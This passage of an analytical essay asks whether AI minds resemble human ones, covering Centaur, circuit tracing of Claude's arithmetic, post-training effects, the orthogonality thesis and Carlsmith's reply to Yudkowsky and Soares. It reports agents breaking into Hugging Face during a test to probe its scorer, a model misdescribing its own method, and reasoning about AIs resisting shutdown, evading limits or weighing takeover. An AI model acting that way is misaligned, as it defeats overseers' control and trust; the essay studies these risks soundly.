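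Chatbots also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues explain these as failures of skill, just as a character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. This is reasonable, but it could make their model impossible to refute if every human-like act counted in its favour and every strange one was put down to a lack of skill. If the explanation is right, strange behaviour should fade as chatbots become more skilled, so an increase would count against their model.

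### Centaur and ten million choices

Chatbots may sound human because they learned how people talk. A harder test is whether a model makes the same choices as people when nobody is writing about those choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) turned 160 psychology experiments into plain text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, in tasks such as gambling between two slot machines or memorizing lists. They trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

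The researchers held back 10% of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with Llama without the extra training, and with models psychologists designed for particular tasks. The table shows the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the model's average loss.

| Test | Centaur | Llama alone | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
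| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

The second test replaced the spaceships that Centaur had seen in training with magic carpets. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The results for Llama alone may matter more for the view that human text makes AI human-like. Llama had not been trained on the experiments, yet it came within a percentage point of the specialized models on new participants.

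Both models had access to each participant's earlier choices, though, which makes prediction easier. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and a model can predict that without representing anything about how the person thinks. So Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur alone in three of the experiments, using its own earlier choices instead of a participant's. In a gambling task, it won about as much as people did and explored uncertain options to a similar extent. In another task, its strategy varied between runs much as strategies vary between people.

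The researchers also tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict brain scans. In one test, 94 people had each made 300 choices inside a scanner, and Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. Since Centaur had learned only from choices, this hints at some resemblance in structure between it and the brain. But a network's activity can help predict a brain's if both merely track the same things, such as whether the last choice was rewarded.

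Critics doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind at all. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested it, and the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's. People can usually repeat about seven digits in order, whereas an article in *Science* reports that Centaur repeated as many as 256.

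Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* covers a later study suggesting that Centaur had memorized patterns in the experiments. When the researchers changed the instructions so that anyone following them would answer differently, Centaur tended to keep giving the original answers. If the finding holds up, Centaur's success on familiar experiments is weaker evidence that it thinks like a human than it seems, though memorization is a less convincing explanation for its results on tasks it had never seen.

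*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. It argues that the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, even data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise says that matching people's answers isn't enough to show that a system is human-like, and that we also have to compare the structures that produce the answers.

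Both criticisms are fair objections to the claim that Centaur explains the human mind, but they are weaker objections to the claim that it behaves like us, which is about style.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model can write like a person but do arithmetic very differently. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of the network's internal steps, traced how those steps influenced one another, and checked the result by suppressing some of the steps in the original network.

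The model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer from the rough size of the two numbers. The other used only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Neither route gives the answer by itself. But if the first route places the answer between 88 and 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this procedure in their tracing.

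The difference makes sense because the model learned to explain addition by predicting explanations that people wrote, nearly all of which describe carrying, but learned to do addition by predicting answers, often without room for intermediate steps. Training adjusted the network until its answers were right, and nothing required its method to match the explanation.

This is good evidence that the model combines a human style with a different mechanism, though not an entirely alien one. People also estimate sums, and they remember that 6 and 9 make 15. The model's false account of its own method may be one of its more human traits, because people are sometimes wrong about their own thinking too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. Most preferred pairs towards the right of the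 row but said they had chosen them for their quality.

A model can also use the school method of carrying digits if it has room to write out the steps. Once it has written "carry the 1", those words become part of the text it works from and can help produce the answer. Reasoning models depend on this kind of written working. Their reasoning relies partly on human ways of expressing things, so changing how they write may also change how they think.

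One commenter on *The persona selection model* applied the same distinction between text and machinery to whole minds. The commenter would bet that a language model trained on the writings of an alien civilization would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us. If so, human text shapes these systems' manner of expression, but most of their structure comes from how developers build and train them.

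### What further training does to the resemblance

If the resemblance to humans comes from pretraining, further training of other kinds could reduce it, especially reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements so far in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They enlarged their collection of experiments to 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, then tested models from three families before and after post-training.

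In almost every comparison, models predicted people less well after post-training, but the declines were slight. The researchers measured them with Cohen's *d*, which divides the average difference by the typical spread of the results. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

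The gap has also grown. In successive generations of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, the average difference for instruction-following models was:

| Generation | Gap after post-training (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Over the same generations, models fresh from pretraining became better at predicting people, so post-training is now removing more of a growing likeness to humans. The gap between models before and after post-training was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that models pick up human mental shortcuts and biases from our writing, and that training for correct answers then removes them. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the change is due to reinforcement learning.

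A model can stop making these human errors and still sound just as human. Describing the participant in the prompt doesn't restore the errors either. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and education, which made almost no difference to how well the models predicted individual people.

Changes in written reasoning would be a more visible sign that models are becoming less human-like. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning when its developers rewarded only results. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research published reasoning by an OpenAI model that used ordinary English words in odd, repetitive ways, and readers couldn't always tell what they meant. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on written reasoning to monitor its models, partly because they can now do more without writing anything down.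 He gives no figures, and his report isn't quite evidence that the models are becoming less human, since people also do much of their thinking silently.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Persona Selection Model predicts that a network's written reasoning will stay readable. It should if the network treats the reasoning as the thoughts of the Assistant, who thinks like a character in a book. But if the network treats the reasoning only as a tool for getting answers, the Persona Selection Model gives no reason to expect it to remain in recognizable English.

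The evidence on how much post-training can teach is also mixed. One study cited by Marks and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that later training mostly brings out what is already there. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities from scratch. Marks and colleagues say that developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that the Persona Selection Model didn't become a worse guide to how chatbots behave, but they think it could become much less useful in future.

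They expect the character to matter less if developers train AI for work that no human character could do, such as running hundreds of factories at once or reading data streams from industrial sensors. Such training would also fit Silver and Sutton's forecast that AI will come to learn mostly from its own experience.

The Assistant's human-like character could also change without any shoggoth taking over. In the comments on *The persona selection model*, a contributor drawing on the scenario *AI 2027* suggested that heavy reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant, for example by stretching what it counts as honest. A co-author of the post compared this to the forelimbs of mammals. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper come from the same ancestral limb, but they no longer look much like it or like each other. The Assistant might similarly descend from human characters and end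 up resembling none of them.

Even pretraining may do less to make future models human-like, because the internet now contains a great deal of text by and about chatbots, and newer models learn from it. Marks and colleagues think that earlier chatbots already influence how newer ones behave. A future Assistant might resemble its predecessors more than it resembles any person.

Further training does not have to reduce the resemblance. Centaur also had further training, and in the 2026 tests it predicted people's choices better than the model it started from, by a *d* of 0.28 on tasks it hadn't seen. Its training rewarded it for matching what people did, including their mistakes. Developers who want correct proofs and working code have little reason to reward a model for copying human mistakes.

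## Whether its goals would be human, and whether safety depends on that

If a system talks like a person, or stops making a person's mistakes, we learn little from that about what it would try to bring about if it became far more capable than we are. Bostrom wrote the best-known argument against the common assumption that a mind much wiser than ours would also be kinder, or would at least want something we could recognize as worth having.

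### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. His examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the digits of pi for ever. He called his claim the orthogonality thesis because orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point's position on one axis doesn't fix its position on the other. Set out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

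1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use that skill in the service of any final goal.
3. Becoming more skilled doesn't force an agent to adopt any particular final goal.
4. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

The first premise defines intelligence as skill at planning. Bostrom chose this definition because he wanted to predict what a system would do, not to judge whether it was wise. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at planning and so count as intelligent under Bostrom's definition.

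Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well, shows why the second premise is plausible. An ideal planner picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

where P is the probability of each outcome and U is how much the agent values it. A more intelligent planner estimates P better and considers more actions, but what it wants is entirely in U. In Deep Blue, the formula for scoring positions did the work of U. If an engineer had reversed the sign of every score, the same search would have worked just as hard at losing.

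Most of the dispute is about the third premise. An objector might say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn what is morally right and therefore want to do it. David Hume denied that beliefs can motivate anyone without a desire. His view supports Bostrom's argument, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even be so strangely built that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

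The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The argument's conclusion is about which combinations of goal and intelligence could exist. Bostrom points out in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build. Similarly, a person of any height can have any first name, but we can't infer from that how many people over two metres tall have a particular name.

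If the thesis is true, a superintelligence need not have human goals, but the thesis doesn't establish how likely it is to have inhuman ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the claim about possibility, then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely, and that this may lead others to give work on AI too high a priority.

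Bostrom also wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This was a natural view if you pictured a programmer writing the goal in code, since a grain of sand is much easier to define than kindness. But programmers don't write a language model's goals in code, and the model learns the concept of kindness from human text. It is no longer obvious which kind of goal is easier to instil, or how to check that a system has it.

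He also expected an AI's goals to be stranger than an alien's. An alien would presumably have evolved, so we could guess that it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake.

### Whether intelligence would find the right goals

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. A moral realist may also believe, as Immanuel Kant did, that more rational beings understand morality better and are more strongly moved by it. On that view, a superintelligence might discover the right goals much as it would discover correct proofs.

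Bostrom answers that even if all this were true of fully rational agents, the orthogonality thesis could still hold, because an agent might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. This answer works only because he defines intelligence so narrowly, which Müller and Cannon (2021) criticize in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. As they reconstruct it, the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity rests on the orthogonality thesis and on the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control.

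They accept each premise on its own, but they think "intelligence" in the first means general intelligence like ours, only more of it, while in the second it means skill at reaching a given goal. The premises therefore can't be combined to support the conclusion.

To show that one meaning can't serve for both, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can think so broadly couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People do have such thoughts, and sometimes change their goals as a result. For example, someone raised to count sand could come to see that it was a waste of a life.

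However, a system can consider a thought without changing its goals in response. The improved AlphaGo could consider whether anything matters more than Go and conclude, based on everything it values, that nothing does. As Müller and Cannon themselves observe, people often give up a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about. The person brought up to count sand also gets bored and lonely, and those feelings are reasons to stop. A machine that valued only winning would have no competing reason to give up that goal.

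Müller and Cannon consider two ways to save the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. One is to deny that any goal is better than another, but they say the argument's supporters have neither stated nor defended this view. The other is to suppose that a machine could see what is right and not be motivated to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs its own argument. The second seems more promising, since people regularly see what is right without being motivated to do it.

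Their objection applies more strongly to the AI that people are actually building. A language model has learned about thousands of human concerns, and its developers reward it for respecting many of them at once. If it has goals at all, some of them may conflict, and reflection could then change what it does, though not necessarily in a way we would like.

Even if moral realism is true, a superintelligence that found the right goals might not have human ones. Müller and Cannon mention, without endorsing the idea, that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically. A machine that accepted them would be a moral success by its own standards, even though humans would consider it a catastrophe.

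### Aims that unlike minds would share

Bostrom thought that final goals could be almost anything, but he expected agents with very different goals to want some of the same means. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that wanted only to calculate pi would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would calculate more digits if it kept running. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a version of itself that no longer cared about pi would calculate fewer digits. Better reasoning, better technology and more computers would help too. The same means would help an AI that wanted to cure diseases.

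A calculation shows why the pattern doesn't depend on the goal. Suppose an AI can reach one outcome by letting people switch it off and nine others only by staying on. If we picked its goal at random, so that each outcome was equally likely to be its favourite, it would have a 9/10 chance of preferring to stay on. With 999 outcomes that required staying on, the chance would be 999/1,000. But developers don't pick goals at random, and they could try to make an AI that favoured the one outcome in which it lets people switch it off.

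An AI with a modest goal might still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the last, but if using resources had no downside for the AI and it had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop.

Bostrom claims only that the shared aims are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so his thesis has exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. The need for intelligence can also fall, as it does for a sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. An agent may also find that resources take more effort to collect than they are worth, or that rivals already own them.

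To the extent that he is right, a superintelligence would pursue some of the same things we do, though perhaps for different reasons. People often gather wealth to gain status, friends or a mate. A superintelligence might gather more wealth than any human ever has without caring about any of those things.

### Pinker on the desire to dominate

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are separate. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. But he takes this as a reason to worry less. Natural selection is a competition, so in our species reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals and accumulate resources. Pinker thinks people who expect a clever machine to enslave us have mistaken this human trait for a feature of intelligence.

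This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a machine with a tyrant's personality, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a machine could seek power without enjoying it or wanting it for its own sake. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this reason. He notes that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but people with all sorts of goals do it because failing to would get in the way of those goals.

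Something similar seems to have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. On that reading, they broke in because it would help with their task, not because they wished to dominate Hugging Face. The incident shows that software without a primate's ancestry can overstep its bounds to reach a goal, though one incident can't show that more capable systems would seek power on a large scale.

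Pinker also discusses machines that harm us by accident, such as one that floods a town because somebody told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He considers such stories self-refuting because they assume that an AI intelligent enough to rearrange matter would fail to understand what people meant, and that engineers skilled enough to build it would give it control without testing it.

The first half of this objection has the same weakness as Mitchell's doubts about the paperclip maker, because an AI could know what people meant and not care. The second half predicts how engineers will behave. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents, much as Pinker would recommend, and the agents broke into Hugging Face during the test.

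### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange goals

Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond possibility and argue that a superintelligence probably would have inhuman goals, with fatal results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published in November 2025, reconstructs the central argument of their book:

1. Anything like today's training will leave AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behaviour.
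2. The world that such an AI wanted most would be almost worthless to people.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world and get what it wanted most.
4. So a superintelligence that people built this way would take over and make the world almost worthless to us.

For the first premise, Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sex and energy-rich food rather than a simple wish to leave descendants. These tastes led to enough surviving children until people invented contraception and ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training shapes an AI just as indirectly, and that new technology would give a superintelligence many more ways to satisfy its drives without doing what its developers intended.

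The second premise depends on how strongly a superintelligence would optimize for its goals. In a forest, a person with a sweet tooth eats ripe fruit, which also contains fibre and vitamins. A factory can make sweet food without either. A superintelligence could separate many more things that normally go together, so even if its idea of a good world differed only slightly from ours, the world it created might lack almost everything we value.

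An AI with strange drives might still be content with a small corner of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a big mixture of preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always do slightly better with more matter and energy. If an AI had 50 unrelated drives and each had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

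With a single drive it would be only 5%, so the argument depends on AIs having many separate drives. Carlsmith doesn't think the book gives a strong reason to expect that. For example, an AI might care only about some odd version of its own reward.

He also doubts the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors aim at genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are before developers shape their behavior. A model could understand honesty without caring about it, but developers at least have the concept to work with.

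Carlsmith adds that fairly basic training has produced assistants that behave well in many situations their training didn't cover. He thinks anyone who treats bad surprises from an AI as evidence that safety is hard should treat good surprises as evidence that it is easier. A commenter on the essay objected that a machine that cared only about reward would also behave well for as long as it couldn't escape its controls, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do once it could.

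### An AI that keeps to limits

In his main reply, Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange but denies that disaster follows. The argument for disaster assumes an AI that will remake the world according to its values, and such an AI would need exactly the right values. Yudkowsky calls a benevolent AI of this kind a "sovereign". Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build one. He points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over, since power is as useful for good long-term goals as for bad ones.

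He would rather have an AI that follows instructions and refuses what he calls rogue actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown. Researchers often call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. This kind of safety relies mainly on how the AI judges its own actions, not on what future it would like. Similarly, a person who is honest in this sense won't tell a lie now even if refusing means she will tell five later, because she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world.

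Carlsmith also objects that an AI can want power somewhat without wanting it enough to act. Whether it acts also depends on how content it is with its other options, how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failure. Some invented numbers show how these interact. Suppose that an AI values a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at −100, both compared with carrying on as it is, and that its dislike of the methods counts for −5 either way. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worthwhile only when

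10p − 100(1 − p) − 5 > 0,

which means that *p* has to be more than about 95%. Security measures that cut its chances to 80% would be enough to deter it. But if success were certain, the fear of failure would no longer count, and it would go ahead because 10 is more than 5. Only a dislike of the methods greater than 10 would stop it then. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares usually assume that a takeover would be as good as free, which may be true of a full superintelligence but needn't be true of the systems that come before it.

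Carlsmith argues that refusing rogue actions doesn't require human concepts. Slightly altered photographs can fool image classifiers, so the classifiers evidently don't recognize cats quite as we do. They are still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those they learned from. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. That AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it actually encounters, and in a way that leads it to seek power. We don't usually expect one of two honest people to cheat us just because they disagree about odd hypothetical cases.

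Carlsmith suspects that a slightly wrong concept does less harm when an AI uses it to rule actions out than when the AI tries to maximize whatever fits it. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can identify most cats correctly, but if it tried to make the most cat-like thing possible, the result might not look like a cat. Yudkowsky and others have argued that slightly wrong values lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a similar argument that slightly wrong reasons for refusing to go rogue would lead to disaster.

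### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, concedes it is quite plausible that current systems have strange motives, if they have any, and that more powerful systems will too. He also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that pursuing slightly wrong long-term values to the extreme would create a world with almost nothing we value.

He also concedes that strangeness makes safety harder. If an AI applied its concepts exactly as we do, we could predict what it would do in a new situation by asking what we would do. If its concepts were alien, we would have to rely on tests, and an AI hiding its intentions could behave well in those.

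People will also want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years. Any limit on an AI's methods will then get in the way of its task, and a capable planner may look for ways round it. If the AI is not allowed to lie, it may find a plan that does the same damage without false statements. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Developers could make the limit absolute, but Carlsmith expects that an AI with an absolute ban on lying would avoid so much that might count as a lie that it would be of little use. If the limit is too weak, the AI will break it when enough is at stake.

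His optimism is mostly about AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still restrain and whose work they could still check. He hopes that such AIs will help researchers find a better way to build anything more powerful. He shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm about a full superintelligence with strange drives. He calls relying on such a machine to refuse power "extremely dangerous", and wants to avoid having to build one. His reply therefore weakens the argument that strange goals would certainly lead to disaster, but it leaves a strong reason to prefer goals that we understand.

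### Pachocki on how AI extends human principles

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares the worry about new situations in an essay of September 2026. He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process from ours, so we can't assume that it follows human principles by default or that it would extend them to new cases as a person would. A child who learns not to take a classmate's pencil will usually understand that taking his lunch is wrong too, but a machine that learns the same rule might apply it to a different set of cases.

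He describes two ways developers now try to give AI good values, and a weakness in each. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents still observed a limit on manipulating people to get what they wanted, but they did other things that were out of bounds and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This looks much like the nearest unblocked neighbour problem.

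The other way is to draw on the good characters in a model's pretraining text, as the Persona Selection Model suggests. Pachocki thinks hard training towards difficult objectives can weaken their influence. A model whose thoughts seem decent may learn to distort its reasoning to justify whatever achieves the objective. People do this too, so a machine could go wrong in a recognizably human way even though it came from an inhuman process.

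Pachocki argues that we can't assume AI will extend principles as humans would, though he doesn't say it always extends them in an alien way. He reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released that month, is significantly better aligned than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. But he says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how these systems apply what they learn to new situations, and that no company has solved the problem well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. His employer sells these systems, so this admission goes against its commercial interest, while his praise for Astra deserves more caution.

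Pachocki asks for more than Carlsmith, who would settle, for now, for an AI that follows instructions and stays within its limits. Pachocki wants one that acts with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity", even when its instructions are unclear or in conflict. If instructions can't cover everything a powerful AI will meet, it will need something else to guide it, and human kindness is an obvious candidate.

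### Building in human motives

Byrnes has worked out one version of this idea in detail, for a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does and whose programmers choose what it finds rewarding. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he proposes starting from two human drives, sympathy and the desire for approval. Sympathy makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. The desire for approval makes it pleasant to believe that people we admire think well of us. He would leave out the pleasure we take in an enemy's pain and the urge to pick fights.

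Byrnes doesn't trust sympathy alone, because a powerful AI that wanted only to make people feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He thinks that in people, the desire for approval grows into pride in being honest and respecting what others want, and that this pride holds us back from such schemes. He tentatively favours a future AI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", one that would take pride in finding the truth and telling people, even when they didn't want to hear it.

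Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI.

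A baby has limited control over its mother, which weakens this otherwise appealing comparison. It can make her get up at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives, and a good mother overrules a toddler many times a day. A superintelligence with a mother's feelings might keep us safe and well fed while making every important decision for us. Parents also tend to put their own children first, so it would matter a great deal whom the AI regarded as its child.

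Byrnes worries about a similar problem with sympathy. People feel it readily for their families and hardly ever for bacteria, and they differ widely in how much they feel for flies. An AI with the same drive might treat us like bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it diverted resources from people to them. Babies and human faces trigger our sympathy partly because we are human, and an AI would lack that starting point unless someone supplied it.

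The more serious objection is that human motives are dangerous in themselves. People seek status, bear grudges and sometimes enjoy cruelty. A programmer who had solved Byrnes's problem could try to leave these motives out, but a developer who copied a whole brain, or trained an AI to imitate people in general, might get them along with kindness. Even the better motives may depend on circumstances that a superintelligence would not share. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he thinks of the shame of getting caught. An AI clever enough never to get caught might not feel that restraint, and one that craved admiration might find it easier to brainwash people into admiring it than to earn their respect.

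Byrnes gives arguments on both sides of whether this is fatal. One reason for hope is that people can take pride in how they would look to Jesus or even to a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. Byrnes also thinks Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, seems to have stayed fairly sane and humble despite his great power. But many rulers have done much worse, and even Lee never had power on the scale of a superintelligence.

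Human-like motives would also make an AI harder to correct. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, the rough human equivalents of shutting down an AI or changing its values. An AI that only wanted to calculate pi would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from calculating more digits, and its developers might be able to remove that reason by changing its task. An AI with an ordinary human wish to go on living would have a reason to resist shutdown whatever its task was.

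## The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both assume that one mind can be more intelligent than another overall. Some critics reject this assumption because they think intelligence is a collection of abilities with no common measure, so "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning. If they are right, we have to say what a mind would be better at than ours before we can ask whether it would resemble ours.

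### Kelly and the missing ladder

Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the magazine *Wired*, argued that intelligence has no single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. If it did, he said, we could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, but nobody has a scientific way to do that. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things.

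Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also denied that human intelligence is general, arguing that it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He expected people to build hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than us at some things but none at everything. He compared them to airplanes, which fly with propellers and fixed wings, a method no animal uses, and thought they would be valuable mainly for their strangeness.

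He argued from engineering that no machine could beat us at everything, because no design can be the best in every respect. A penknife with a dozen tools, for example, does each job worse than a proper tool would. But this trade-off applies to designs with the same resources. A modern phone takes better photographs than an early digital camera and calculates faster than an early computer, because it has far better parts. A machine with much more computing power than a brain could make many compromises and still outperform us at each task.

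Kelly was writing before general-purpose language models, which have done better than he expected. In November 2026 Anthropic released one of these models, Claude Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it beat most purpose-built robot controllers on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. That is only one test, but Kelly said a general-purpose mind couldn't outperform specialized ones.

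He also argued that only something like brain tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed, so large silicon minds would be unlike ours. Language models already talk like people at a useful speed, so he was wrong if he meant that silicon minds wouldn't sound human, but he may still be right that they would work differently from ours. He ended by conceding that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

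### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case. They reject the idea that AI progresses along a single line, from narrow systems that do one job, through human-level general intelligence, to superintelligence. To place a system on that line, we would have to list every type of mental task, decide how much each one matters, and combine the results into a score. They argue that any such formula would be arbitrary, since another about as reasonable could give the same system a very different score. IQ tests don't solve the problem. Language models can beat the human average on them, but a test that correlates with broader abilities in people need not do so in machines.

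One proposal treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. No mind succeeds everywhere. The best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall, and most human plans would fail immediately in the deep sea. On this view, there is no threshold at which a system becomes generally intelligent, and intelligence is not a single quantity that a system can have more or less of.

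Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A machine is outwardly familiar if it acts like us on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same mechanisms. We can therefore compare a machine's strengths and mistakes with ours without first deciding whether it is "above" us.

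They expect AI to remain strange because its architecture is so different from a brain's and it didn't evolve to survive as animals did. For the same reason, they expect people to keep some advantages. They think AI is much more likely to be far ahead of us in some ways and behind in others than to outperform us at virtually everything.

If they are right, one odd failure is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle looks stupid to us, but our optical illusions might look just as stupid to a mind that didn't share them. They also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become just like us before it surpasses us could be caught off guard, because it may never go through a humanlike stage.

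### The chance of winning at everything

Suppose that we compare two minds on *n* independent abilities, and each has an even chance of being better at any one of them. The chance that the first beats the second on all of them is

(1/2)ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ.

If two minds are equally likely to be better at each ability, independently of the others, the chance that the first is better at all of them is 1 in 1,024 for ten abilities and about one in a million for twenty. The second mind has the same chance, so with ten abilities there is a 99.8% chance that each mind is better at something. We then can't say which is more intelligent overall without deciding how much each ability matters.

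Real abilities are not fully independent, at least in people. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If all abilities rose and fell together, the chance that a randomly chosen mind would beat another at every ability would be one half, however many abilities we counted.

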